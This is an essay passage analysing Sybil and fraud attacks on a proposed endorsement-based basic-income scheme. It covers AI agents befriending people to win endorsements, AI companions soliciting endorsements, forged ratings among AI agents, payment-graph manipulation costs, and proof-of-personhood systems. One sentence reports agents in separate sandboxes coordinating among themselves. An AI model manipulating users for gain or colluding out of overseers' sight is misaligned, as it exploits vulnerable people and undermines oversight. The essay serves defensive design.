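At the usual damping factor (*d* = 0.85), an operator whose fakes survive for a year could fail with 440 people for every one he won over. I expect a patient, friendly agent to do better than that. Lowering *d* to 0.5 helps because it cuts the fakes' income by 82% but the honest person's by only 41%. Finding fakes quickly also helps. If *d* were 0.5 and fakes were detected within a month, the operator would have to succeed about as often as the Facebook accounts did with strangers, while asking for a much bigger favour.

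The operator also needs at least two accounts that can receive money. The people Gressel and colleagues interviewed paid $70–100 for a social media or dating profile set up with someone's identity documents. A payment scheme would presumably have stricter checks, but even if each account cost $1,000, the operator would recover the money in four months from a tenth of one endorsement. The same two accounts could collect endorsements from thousands of people.

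The attack could be profitable with human labour too, since a worker who costs $600 a month and keeps up 40 conversations also costs $15 per relationship. At *d* = 0.85 the incentive exists even without AI, although AI makes the operation easier to expand and harder for the police to raid.

Popular people would be especially attractive targets. The nurse endorsed by ten average people received $8,650 a month, so a tenth of her endorsement would bring a group of fake accounts about $4,900. On Facebook, people with more friends were more likely to accept a stranger's request, and fraudsters on Renren sought out popular users for the same reason. Ruderman, by contrast, thought that well-connected people might be harder to trick.

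The fund's total size matters less than the average payment. If the average were $100 instead of $1,000, a tenth of an endorsement would bring the fakes $57 at *d* = 0.85 and $10 at *d* = 0.5. The $10 would not cover $15 of conversation a month, though the agent could talk less. If the average were $2,000, the same tenth of an endorsement would bring $1,133 and $200.

Adding participants at the same average payment doesn't change the value of each endorsement, but it gives the operator more people to approach. In a pilot with 1,000 participants, winning a tenth of an endorsement from one person in a hundred would bring in less than $6,000 a month, which might not justify developing the software. The same success rate among a million people would bring in about $5.6 million a month. Courting all of them for a month would cost $15 million, which the operator would recover in about three months.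 A small pilot could therefore find little fraud because it was too small to attract professionals.

A loss of $5.6 million a month is only about half a percent of the fund, but it depends heavily on how often fakes win endorsements. If people gave fakes a tenth of their endorsement at the rate Facebook users accepted friend requests from strangers, the fakes would collect about $99 million a month at *d* = 0.85 and $19 million at *d* = 0.5. At the acceptance rate for requests from friends of friends, they would collect $236 million and $52 million.

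### Endorsing the owner of an AI companion

The discussion so far assumes that people would withdraw their endorsements if they knew an AI ran the account, but some might not. Suppose a widow talks every evening to an AI companion that she knows is software. She feels less lonely, and out of gratitude she gives its owner a tenth of her endorsement. The owner is a real person with one account, so there is no attack edge for a trust metric to limit and no false identity for a check to detect.

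People can come to trust an AI that doesn't pretend to be human. During the first four weeks of the study by Velez and colleagues, before any persuasion about basic income, participants' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The increase was small, and the researchers were paying participants to use the chatbot. People might put more trust in a companion they chose. The result for open persuasion suggests that many users would agree if such a companion asked them to endorse its owner.

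There is a good case for counting the widow's endorsement, because she knows better than the people running the scheme what has improved her life. HumaneRank would presumably pay a novelist she had never met whose books comforted her, and writing software can take as much skill and effort as writing a novel.

The difficulty is that one companion service can talk to 100,000 people each evening, while a neighbour can visit only a few. If each of those people gave the service's owner a tenth of an average endorsement, he would receive about $8.5 million a month, possibly on top of their subscription fees. If he and his wife endorsed only each other, they would receive about $54 million. Much of this would come from people who would otherwise have endorsed a neighbour or a friend.

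A cap on individual payments would reduce these amounts, but the owner could ask users to endorse his employees and relatives instead. The scheme could also refuse to count endorsements for what software does. It would then have to ask the widow why she gave her endorsement, and decide whether to count endorsements of a therapist who drafts her messages with AI.

A narrower rule would forbid AI companions from asking for endorsements or treating users differently depending on whom they endorse. Inspectors could test large services by posing as customers. The widow could still reward the owner if the idea was her own, but her companion could not bring it up when she was lonely.

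## Ratings among AI agents in 2026: measured fraud and tested defences

An operator in HumaneRank has to win people over, which may take weeks of conversation. In a market where AI agents hire and rate each other, an operator can run both the reviewers and the agents they review. These markets show what it takes to get an endorsement when there is nobody to persuade, although they don't divide an income among humans.

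### What a forged rating costs

ERC-8004 is a public standard for recording who AI agents are and how well they have served their customers. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. Anyone can register an agent or rate one. The only rule against cheating is that an agent's owner or operator can't rate it from their own account, which they can get around by opening another.

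Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents, most of which seemed to do nothing. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service.

The standard lets other software look up an agent's average rating. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and its operator wants to lift the average to 90 out of 100. The number of perfect ratings he needs is

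$$k = n\,\frac{90-m}{100-90}$$

An agent with three ratings averaging 80 needs three more to forge a reputation. Most agents had so few ratings that the typical agent needed only one more. The only cost is the blockchain's transaction fee, so the median cost of forging a reputation was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. At those prices, all 155,300 ratings in the study would have cost about $620.

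Ruining a reputation is just as easy, because the standard puts almost no limit on the numbers people can enter. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. HumaneRank would not have this problem, since each person's endorsements add up to 1.

There was little to gain from cheating. Among agents on Base whose income Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received 70 cents in total. The standard's designers had also warned that a plain average is easy to fake, and expected other services to filter the reviewers, but those services mostly don't exist yet.

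### How many reviewers were fake

A new account needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it some. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first sent money to each reviewer, who first sent money to that sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers as Sybils if their money led back to the same original account.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
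| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Without the flagged reviewers, 28,425 of the 34,461 rated agents would have no valid ratings left.

The flags' accuracy is hard to judge because there is no list of known fakes to check them against. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from one account. Those customers would all share a first funder, and Xiong and colleagues don't mention excluding exchanges. A company that honestly tests agents from several accounts would show the same pattern.

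Some of the flagged reviewers clearly behaved like software, but their ratings did not always look fraudulent. One group of 20 accounts wrote about three quarters of all ratings on BNB Smart Chain and usually gave a score of 70, an unlikely choice for promoting an agent. Among agents there that also had ratings from other reviewers, removing the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 9 points. On Ethereum, removing them lowered the median agent's score by 11 points, which is much more consistent with fake reviewers promoting their owners' agents.

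The flags also missed what may be the clearest case of fraud. On Base, 80 accounts each gave perfect scores to ten agents, one after another, and 79 of them were never active again. All 80 had received their first money through the same smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, but the flagging rule ignored money from smart contracts.

On Base, 770 ratings came with a claimed proof of payment. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of these, the same percentage as for ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs mean little because nobody verifies them. But they traced 668 of the proofs to real payments, so over 600 of the ratings from flagged reviewers had a real payment behind them. Either operators were paying themselves to make their ratings look genuine, or many of the flagged reviewers were real customers.

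I would therefore put more weight on two findings that don't depend on the flags. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a completed task. And 93.8% of reviewers on Base had never made the kind of payment agents normally use to buy services. Even if every reviewer were a different person, most of these ratings would be weak evidence of whether an agent does good work.

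Rings of agents may not need a human organiser. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 report by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. The report found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had coordinated among themselves.

### Counting payments instead of ratings

An obvious remedy is to ignore agents' ratings of each other and look at whom they pay. Many agents pay through x402, a protocol that lets software buy from a website with digital dollars as part of an ordinary web request.

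But payments can be fake too. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, warn that inflating the number of x402 payments costs almost nothing, because a third party covers the fees and the blockchain doesn't show who controls an account. An operator who owns both the buyer and the seller gets the money back and can spend it again, so a payment is expensive to fake only if the money goes to somebody else.

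Anduin, a rating system from the digital-currency company Circle, makes use of this (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). It builds a graph with buyers on one side and sellers on the other, where each arrow shows how much a buyer has recently paid a seller. When Ada looks for a new seller, trust flows from her to the sellers she already pays, then to their other customers, and then to the other sellers those customers pay. A new seller's score is the maximum flow that can reach it from Ada, much as in Levien's work on trust metrics.

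Suppose an attacker wants his own seller to do well on Ada's list. His fake customers can pay that seller any amount, since he gets the money back. But to connect it to Ada, they also have to pay sellers she uses, and he doesn't get that money back. Ada's trust can reach his seller only through those payments, so if they total *m* dollars, his seller's score can't exceed *m*, however many fake customers he creates.

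The drawback of plain maximum flow is that many sellers get the same score. Suppose Ada has paid a translation service $4. Ben has paid $8 each to the translation service and a mapping service, and Cleo has paid each of them $1. The mapping service scores 4, because only $4 of trust leaves Ada, and any other seller that can absorb all $4 would tie with it. Ramji and colleagues also tried an "amplified" version, which multiplies Ada's $4 by the number of the translation service's customers who also use the mapping service. Ben and Cleo both do, so $8 of trust can now leave Ada and the mapping service scores 8. To match that score, an attacker would have to pay the translation service $8.

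### What it cost to manipulate Anduin

Ramji and colleagues collected records of 66 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026. The payments totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. They calculated scores from the 90 days up to 21 June and checked whether these predicted which new seller each buyer would pay next. They could test this on only 813 of the 136,646 buyers, because most either didn't return within a month or stayed with sellers they knew.

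They then calculated the minimum an attacker would have to spend to get his own seller to the top of all 813 buyers' lists, or into the top 25. They compared this with the standard method, collaborative filtering, which counts how many customers a new seller shares with the sellers a buyer already uses.

| Score | Buyers whose next new seller it ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
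|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Manipulating the amplified version costs 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent. That is 23 times the cost of manipulating collaborative filtering, and the amplified version is almost as accurate. Plain maximum flow predicted badly, partly because it produced ties for 78% of buyers.

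The 20% applies only to first place on everyone's list. A place in the top 25 costs 1.3% of the buyers' spending. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker interested only in that buyer could get first place on its list for $291, or 2.3% of what it had spent.

The limit also applies to each seller separately. An attacker who owns 25 sellers could have the same fake customers pay all of them, and so take the top 25 places for the price of first place plus some fees. The attacks were only calculated on past data, which may include fake purchases. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from an account to itself, but that would not remove payments between two accounts run by the same operator.

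### When the attacker is already a supplier

The proof assumes that the attacker controls no seller the buyer already uses. *AgentValve* (2026), a system for deciding which payments agents may authorise, depends on a similar limit. Fake accounts can't increase the trust that honest agents extend to the fake accounts' part of the graph, but honest agents can still extend it by mistake.

An attacker could get around Anduin's assumption by first offering something cheap and useful, like the honey pots that web spammers used. Suppose Ada spends $1 on the attacker's weather forecasts. His fake customers can now connect to her by paying the forecasting service, and he gets that money back too. Each fake customer costs him only the fees for two transactions, or about 3.4 cents at the average fee in the study.

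Under plain maximum flow, this does limited damage, because no more than Ada's $1 of trust can pass through the forecasting service. But in the amplified version, every fake customer who also pays the attacker's other seller adds another $1 to that seller's score. A hundred fake customers would add $100 and cost the attacker about $3.40. The version that did best in the tests is therefore much more vulnerable if the assumption fails, and an attacker can make it fail without much difficulty by selling good weather forecasts for a while.

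Anduin also doesn't help a buyer who hasn't paid anyone yet. A new seller gets no score until it has a customer who shares a supplier with the person searching. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list of approved sellers, so somebody still has to choose who goes on that list.

### TraceRank and AgentRank-UC

*Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025) describes TraceRank, a method that rates accounts by who pays them. Accounts start with a reputation based on outside evidence, such as a good trading record, or at zero if they have none. Each payment then passes reputation from payer to payee.

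They illustrate this with an invented example. A spam service attracts 10,000 payments of $1 from new accounts, while a good one receives $5,000 in 50 payments from experienced traders. The new accounts have no reputation to pass on, so the good service ranks higher. Shi and Joo did not test the method on real or simulated data, and their formula has a weakness that the example doesn't reveal. The score of account *i* is

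$$r_i = s_i + \alpha \sum_j w_{ji}\, r_j$$

where *s* is the starting reputation, *α* works like PageRank's damping factor, and larger and more recent payments get a larger weight *w*. In PageRank, the weights that each person *gives* add up to 1. In TraceRank, the weights that each account *receives* add up to 1, so an account gets a fraction of its payers' average reputation, and payers can pass on their reputation any number of times.

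If *α* is 0.85 and a trader with a score of 100 pays one cent to a new service with no other customers, the service gets a score of 85. It can then send one cent to each of 1,000 other new accounts, which get 72 each. This is close to the strong form of transitive trust that Seuken and Parkes proved people can exploit without limit. The averaging also makes sabotage possible. If new accounts sent 10,000 one-cent payments to the good service in the example, they would cut the reputation it receives by about 30% at a cost of $100 plus fees.

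AgentRank-UC combines two PageRank-like scores, a usage score for how often other agents use an agent and a competence score for how well it does the work. The competence score depends on success, quality, speed, cost and safety, as reported by the agents that hired it. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, prove that a group of colluders can't get the entire ranking score just by hiring each other. This guarantee is weak, because if ten colluders in a market of 100 agents had 8% of the competence score and the two scores counted equally, the theorem would still allow them 88% of the combined score with the usual damping factor.

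The simulation gave better results. Among 100 agents, a group of five to ten colluders got 14–17% of the total when only use counted, 11–12% under AgentRank-UC, which counts both use and competence, and 8–9% when only competence counted. The competence reports therefore limited the colluders' share, and including use raised it. The simulated colluders reported honestly on each other's mediocre work. Real colluders would presumably report that the work was excellent, and nobody tested that. Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose auditing 1–5% of the reports, which might help, but the simulation didn't include audits.

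Another simulation is also too small to settle much. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) ranks agents separately by topic and triples the weight of an interaction if one agent paid the other. In a test with 50 agents, the worst of four attacks lowered the share of suitable agents in the top five from 78% to 74%. The test ran only ten searches, so this is a difference of two agents across all the results. A ring of five colluding agents apparently raised the number of suitable agents by one.

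### What carries over to people

If HumaneRank required every endorser to pass a good identity check, nobody could forge a rating there for about a quarter of a cent. But that price shows that the act of endorsing does little to protect the scheme. An operator who already has the accounts can submit 100,000 endorsements almost as easily as 100.

Counting payments between people would make some forgeries expensive. It would also partly answer Aaronson's worry about networks that exist only to settle who gets what, because people usually buy things for other reasons. But it would give the rich more influence. In the Anduin data, 79 of the 813 buyers accounted for 91% of the spending, so they would have had nearly all the influence.

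The scheme could make large payments count for less per dollar, as TraceRank does by taking logarithms. But people could then gain by splitting their payments. Under TraceRank's weights, 100 payments of $1 together count 15 times as much as one payment of $100. Adding up each person's payments before taking the logarithm would fix this, as long as nobody had more than one account.

A more basic objection is that payments mostly go to people who already earn money. Someone who cares for an elderly neighbour without pay would get nothing from the scheme. If HumaneRank is meant to reward things that markets don't pay for, it can't use purchases as its evidence.

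Charging for each endorsement instead would also favour the rich, because an honest person living on $150 a month could not afford a fee high enough to deter rings.

Anduin's limit on fake trust is also hard to turn into a limit on payments, because Anduin gives every buyer a private list. If an attacker fools Ada, Ben isn't harmed. HumaneRank has one fund, so it would need a way to combine everyone's lists.

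Suppose it divided $850 on behalf of each person, in proportion to the plain maximum-flow scores on her list. Dan spends $1 at a bakery that Ada uses and pays his brother $1, which his brother quietly gives back. The brother now has a score of 1 on Ada's list. If the other scores on it add up to 2,000, he gets about 42 cents of her $850. Dan's dollar at the bakery also gives his brother a score on the lists of its other customers. If 1,000 of them have lists like Ada's, the brother collects about $425 a month. The brothers need no fake accounts, and the only money they spend is the $1 for bread.

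Tracing money may be more useful for finding fraud than for setting payments. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of all accounts with the same funder. HumaneRank could trace where its payments go, since an operator with 1,000 accounts eventually has to collect the money. The operator could spread it over many bank accounts, but that would take more effort than writing endorsements.

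A strict limit of this kind would hurt families who share a bank account and migrants who send money home through the same transfer company. The scheme could instead use shared destinations to decide whom to investigate, and keep paying people until an investigator has spoken to them.

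## Proof of personhood: designs and record

Proof of personhood aims to prevent an operator from ever opening a second account, so that an investigator would not need to trace payments to find 1,000 of them. With a perfect check, HumaneRank could give each person exactly one restart share. Unverified accounts could then gain only through attack edges, and they would gain nothing if the scheme paid only verified people.

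In practice, personhood checks sometimes admit invented people and sometimes reject real ones. An operator gets at least $150 a month for each invented person admitted. A real person who is rejected loses her whole income from the scheme, including the part meant for people whom nobody endorses.

### What a credential has to do

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that lets people show a website that they are real without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues expect it to withstand progress in AI because an AI system can't pass as a human offline or break modern cryptography. Applicants therefore have to do something offline at some point, such as appearing in person or obtaining a passport.

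"Personhood Credentials" sets two requirements for a credential system. The first is that each issuer gives a person at most one credential. The issuer has to check for earlier applications by the same person, and holders have to authenticate again from time to time to limit the use of stolen and sold credentials. The second is that holders keep their privacy by showing each website a different pseudonym, which the issuer and the websites can't link to the others even if they pool their records.

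A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, can meet both requirements. The holder's phone combines a secret number with the website's name to produce a code, and proves that the secret belongs to a valid credential. HumaneRank would always get the same code from the same credential, so it could detect a second application. Any other website would get an unrelated code.

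Adler and colleagues argue for having several issuers, so that no single government or company decides who counts as a person online. Someone could then hold a handful of credentials, which is too few to flood a forum with fake opinions but enough to exploit an income scheme. A person with credentials from five issuers could open five accounts, have them endorse each other, and collect about $5,000 a month. To prevent this, HumaneRank would have to choose one issuer or make the issuers compare their lists, and either would lose some of the protection that several issuers provide.

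### Scanning irises

The best-known biometric system is World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. Its device, the Orb, is a sphere that photographs people's faces and irises. Enrolment works roughly as follows:

1. The Orb takes the pictures and uses its sensors to check that a living person is in front of it.
2. Software converts the pattern of the irises into a string of bits, called an iris code.
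3. The system compares this code with those of everyone already enrolled, and refuses the applicant if it finds a close match.
4. Otherwise, it adds a public key from the applicant's phone to the list of verified people. The phone keeps the matching secret and uses it to make zero-knowledge proofs.

The third step gets harder as the system grows. If the codes of two different people match by mistake with probability *p*, and *N* people apply, the expected number of people wrongly refused is about

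$$\frac{pN^2}{2}$$

because there are about *N*²/2 pairs of applicants. If *p* were one in a billion, the system would wrongly refuse about 500 of the first million applicants and 162,000 of the first 18 million. This is one reason to use irises, which differ much more between people than faces do. A person whom the system wrongly refuses may not be able to solve the problem by trying again, since her eyes will still resemble the same stranger's.

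### Passports and tax numbers

A modern passport has a chip that holds the owner's details and the government's digital signature. A phone can read the chip, check the signature and produce a zero-knowledge proof that the owner has a valid passport. World now offers something similar alongside its iris scan. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* describes a "Proof of Attributes" that can confirm details such as age or nationality from government credentials without revealing the holder's identity.

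Using documents costs much less than sending Orbs around a country. Adler and colleagues suggest that a state could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number. A country with an accurate population register may not need anything else to run HumaneRank.

Documents don't correspond one-to-one with people, though. Some people have two nationalities and two passports, and many have no passport. A renewed passport usually has a new number, so the system must also stop its owner from enrolling again after a renewal. A corrupt official who can issue genuine documents to invented people defeats the check completely, because the signatures will be valid.

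### Being in one place at a time

The computer scientist Bryan Ford proposed "pseudonym parties" in 2008. Everyone who wants a credential goes to one of many meeting places on the same day. The organisers close the doors at a fixed time. People then leave one by one, and each gets a single token, for example by having a code on their phone scanned. They don't have to give a name, and nobody gets two tokens because a person can't be in two places at once.

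In *Proof-of-Personhood*, Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues adapted the idea for cryptocurrencies, whose usual security methods favour people with a lot of computing power or coins. Encointer, a system of local currencies, replaces the large gatherings with many small ones. Its software assigns people to groups at random, and all the groups meet at the same time in different places. Members confirm each other's attendance on their phones, and everyone who came receives newly issued currency as a basic income. Random assignment makes it hard for friends to end up together and vouch for someone who isn't there.

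AI agents don't weaken the basic argument, because they can't supply extra bodies. The difficulty is that everyone has to turn up. If HumaneRank held one meeting a year, an unendorsed person who was in hospital that day would lose $1,800. Officials could verify people at home, but then the scheme would depend on their honesty. It would also depend on the honesty of the organisers, one of whom might report 400 people at a village meeting that only 40 attended. Witnesses could count the people leaving and compare the number with the published list of tokens.

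### Vouching for each other

*Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews proof-of-personhood systems that try to do without a central issuer. Many of them use vouching.

BrightID users connect with people they know and can also join a video call on which an existing member checks them. To reach a higher level called Bitu, an applicant needs enough people who already have that level to vouch for them, according to Autonomys' *Introduction to Proof-of-Personhood*. Reclaim Protocol's *We are thinking about Proof of Personhood wrong* argues that AI can now fake the video call convincingly. Reclaim offers a competing method, but the claim is plausible. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call on which every other participant was a deepfake.

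Duniter is software for currencies that pay every member the same basic income. Its main currency, the Ğ1, started in France in 2017. Under its original rules, a newcomer needs certifications from five members and must be within five steps of 80% of the well-connected members. Each member must wait five days between issuing certifications and can have up to 100 in force. Certifications expire after two years.

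These rules slow an attacker but don't stop him. Suppose he persuades five real people to certify the same five fake accounts. If those people are three steps from most of the well-connected members, the fakes are four steps away, and any accounts the fakes certify are five steps away, which is the limit. The five fakes can issue a total of 500 certifications, enough to admit another 100 accounts, although the last of these would take about 500 days to get in. In HumaneRank, the 105 fakes would collect $15,750 a month in restart shares alone.

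A vouching graph is itself an endorsement graph, in which each endorsement means "this is a real person", so it has the same weakness to attack edges. If HumaneRank used one as its identity check, the two defences would tend to fail together, because an AI agent that had spent a month befriending someone could ask her to vouch for its account and endorse it in the same conversation.

In Circles, another basic income currency, each user judges others from their own position in the trust graph, instead of relying on one list of real people. Members issue their own personal money. A fake account's money is worthless unless somebody agrees to accept it, so the loss falls on those who trusted the fake. But a real person whom nobody trusts also ends up with worthless money, and HumaneRank's $150 is meant for that person.

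### World in late 2026

*AI正在批量制造“幽灵”* (小金牙, 2026) reports that the Orbs had verified nearly 18 million people in 160 countries by July 2026. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* gave the same rounded figure in March, so growth may have slowed. World has shown that many people will accept an iris scan, but 18 million is about 0.2% of humanity. India's Aadhaar has enrolled more than a billion people with fingerprints and iris scans, although it ties each record to a name.

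*Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) lists World's legal troubles. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning and called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". A year later, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there. In October 2025, the Philippine privacy regulator told it to stop operating. Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also intervened.

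The Kenyan and Philippine decisions matter most for an income scheme, because in both cases the authorities objected to World giving people cryptocurrency in return for a scan. The Philippine regulator found that this was "undue influence" and invalidated people's consent. If tokens can do that, $150 a month could too. HumaneRank would probably need a law that allowed the scans without relying on consent, and another way to enrol people who refused them.

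World's finances are a further risk. Its token has lost about 95% of its peak value, and Tools for Humanity, the company behind it, told staff about layoffs in June 2026. World now charges businesses that use its identity checks. A scheme that paid a million people would need a plan in case its identity provider closed.

Some people have also sold their credentials. In May 2023, news outlets reported that buyers in China were paying $30 or less for World IDs that people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya had obtained. In the running example, a buyer would recover that price within six days.

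World has since made a stolen or purchased credential harder to use. Its Face Auth feature, piloted in September 2024, compares a live selfie with the picture taken by the Orb and stored on the user's phone. A version for the video service Zoom, widely available since October 2026, also compares both pictures with the person on the call. The result lasts 24 hours by default, though employers can extend it to 30 days. Anyone who buys a credential now needs the seller to take a selfie whenever a website asks for this check, which the seller may be willing to do for a fee.

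### Real people working for operators

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, requires people to prove their personhood again every few weeks. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) studies its first three years. Nikulin founded Idena and Berman holds its tokens, so neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate its failures.

Every one to three weeks, all participants logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. Each puzzle showed photos in two orders, only one of which made a sensible story. Bots failed these puzzles throughout the period studied, and hardly anyone could solve them for two accounts at once. Current AI models could probably solve them easily. Successful participants earned tokens and the right to vote on changes to the system.

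Idena also made buying an account risky. It locked 20% of an account's earnings, and anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw this money by closing the account. A seller could therefore keep a copy of the key, take the buyer's payment and then withdraw the locked money. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, this discouraged trade in accounts.

Operators responded by hiring people instead of buying their accounts. These people solved the puzzles, while the operators held the keys and collected the tokens. One operator in Russia said he had found more than 500 people who would take part for local currency. Another in Indonesia had over 1,400 paid accounts. Some participants used modified software that hid their key from them, so they could not have taken the tokens even if they had known about them.

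The arrangement was profitable because the rewards were high by local standards. The median reward was $14 for about 15 minutes of work, or $56 an hour. Median hourly wages were about $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. Ohlhaver and colleagues don't know exactly what operators paid, but operators could have paid the local wage and kept nearly all of the reward.

By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of all Idena accounts and received almost half of the rewards. The top three controlled about 19% of accounts. Idena then stopped treating every person equally and began giving more weight to people who had locked up more money.

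Some of these groups may have been voluntary, since running the software was a nuisance and an informed participant could sensibly let somebody else do it for a share of the reward. The blockchain records looked the same whether members understood the deal or had no idea what their accounts were worth.

HumaneRank would be a better target. Suppose an operator offers unendorsed people $300 a month for control of their verified accounts, twice what they would otherwise get. If he has the accounts endorse each other, each receives $1,000, so he keeps $700 per account. With 1,400 people, he would make $980,000 a month. Members of an ordinary endorsement ring can break their promises to endorse each other, but here the operator would submit the endorsements himself. If operators controlled 40% of all accounts in this way, they would collect $400 million of the $1 billion fund every month, before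 paying the account holders.

A monthly selfie or iris scan would not prevent this, because Idena already required a living human at every ceremony and the operators made sure one was there.

### Students who don't exist

Most organisations still rely on ordinary identity checks, such as names, numbers and uploaded documents. These can work badly when an application leads to money, as American colleges have found. Fraudsters enrol invented or stolen identities as students and claim financial aid. To keep receiving aid, each "ghost student" has to log in, hand in homework and sometimes answer a teacher's messages. A person used to have to do all this, but AI can now do most of it.

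小金牙 reports that California's community colleges received about 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024 and confirmed 223,000 fake enrolments. If each enrolment came from a separate application, almost one in five fraudulent applications succeeded. In some courses, fake students took all the places and kept real students out.

Adding 223,000 accounts like these to the running example would bring their operators about $27 million a month in restart shares. If the fakes all endorsed each other, they would collect about $182 million without any endorsements from real people.

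The federal government has tightened its checks. The Education Department says it blocked more than $1 billion in student aid fraud in 2025, though that figure covers all kinds of student aid fraud and doesn't show how much the department missed. In April 2026 it began screening every aid application in real time, and it selected about 300,000 earlier applications for another identity check. Some employers that had encountered fake job applicants went back to meeting new staff in person.

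The colleges' experience is strong evidence against relying on uploaded documents, but not against all identity checks. Adler and colleagues note that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a driving licence, and that criminals can also buy photos of real people holding their passports. Neither trick would let someone forge the signature on a passport chip or get an invented person into a pseudonym party.

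### One identity or several

Even a system that accurately limited everyone to one identity might be harmful. Vitalik Buterin, who proposed the discount for pairs of donors, has written about this repeatedly. In 2019 he argued that a second identity should be much harder to get than the first, but that ruling it out completely was "both impossible and potentially harmful".

Buterin's 2023 essay on biometric proof of personhood discusses four risks: loss of privacy, exclusion of people who can't reach or use the scanner, too much power for the company that runs the system, and security failures. He pointed out that outsiders can't easily verify how an Orb was built, so a dishonest manufacturer could add a hidden function that creates any number of fake people, even if all the published software were flawless. He didn't think documents or vouching solved every problem either, and he favoured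 using several methods together.

In June 2025 he went further, arguing that serious risks remain even if zero-knowledge proofs hide everyone's name. Biometric Update's *Ethereum co-founder warns of privacy risks* quotes him as saying that the risks come "specifically from attempting to uphold a one-identity-per-person property". Many people now have one account under their own name and another for things they don't want their boss to read. If every website allowed only one account per person, they would have to choose between the two. A government or employer could also force people to hand over the secret behind all their pseudonyms. And any single method will wrongly exclude some people, such as those who are stateless or have damaged eyes.

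Buterin also rejected the opposite approach, in which anyone can have as many accounts as they can pay for. He suggested that the cost of holding *N* identities should ideally rise with *N*². Someone who spent 10,000 times as much as an ordinary person would then have only 100 times as many votes. To get roughly this effect, he wanted many kinds of identity to coexist, with none used by nearly everybody. CryptoSlate covered this proposal in *Vitalik Buterin says pluralistic ZK digital IDs are the ‘best realistic solution’*.

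His formula suits votes better than income, because an extra income pays back what the identity cost and an extra vote doesn't. If *N* identities cost *cN*², the first costs *c* and the second costs 3*c*. In the running example, a second account that lasted a year would bring an unendorsed person $1,800 in restart shares, so *c* would have to be at least $600 to make it unprofitable. If the two accounts endorsed each other, the second would add $1,850 a month, and *c* would have to be $7,400. No honest person who depended on the basic income could pay that for a first identity.

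Others defend a strict limit of one identity per person. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, argues that every real person should have the same right to take part, whatever their documents or affiliations. People can't have an equal voice if some have more identities than others. His pseudonym parties also answer part of the privacy objection, because attendees never give their names and can start again under a new pseudonym at the next party. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* describes the ideal as a first identity that costs nothing and a second that nobody can buy at any price. World argues, more practically, that websites will need limits per human because the number of AI agents can keep growing while the number of humans stays finite.

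For HumaneRank, the case for one identity is strong. Most people already have a single tax number, and receiving money through one account doesn't stop them from writing under several names elsewhere. But the account would also list the people its owner endorses, which could reveal her religion, her political friends or the counsellor who helped her leave a violent marriage. Without a second account for the sensitive names, she would have to choose between supporting those people and keeping her connection to them private.

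### Renting and coercion

Adler and colleagues warn that people who can secretly lend their credentials may set up "authentication farms", which help bots pass checks meant for humans. An honest issuer can do little to stop this at enrolment, because every applicant is a real person applying for the first time.

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes judging a system by what an attacker has to pay for second, third and later identities. Renting looks very bad by that measure, because Idena's operators could probably hire the thousandth person for about the same price as the tenth. The cost of extra identities then rises only in proportion to their number, which also undermines Buterin's *N*² rule.

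Paying people more would make them less willing to rent out their accounts, but it would also make each account worth more to an operator. Letting people easily take back control of their accounts may be a better protection. If anyone could walk into an office, prove who they were and replace the key to their account, an operator could lose his investment at any time. Many of Idena's participants could not take back control because they never had their own keys. This right would also help people whose phones had been stolen, but it would do less for people who had willingly rented out their accounts and were satisfied with the price.

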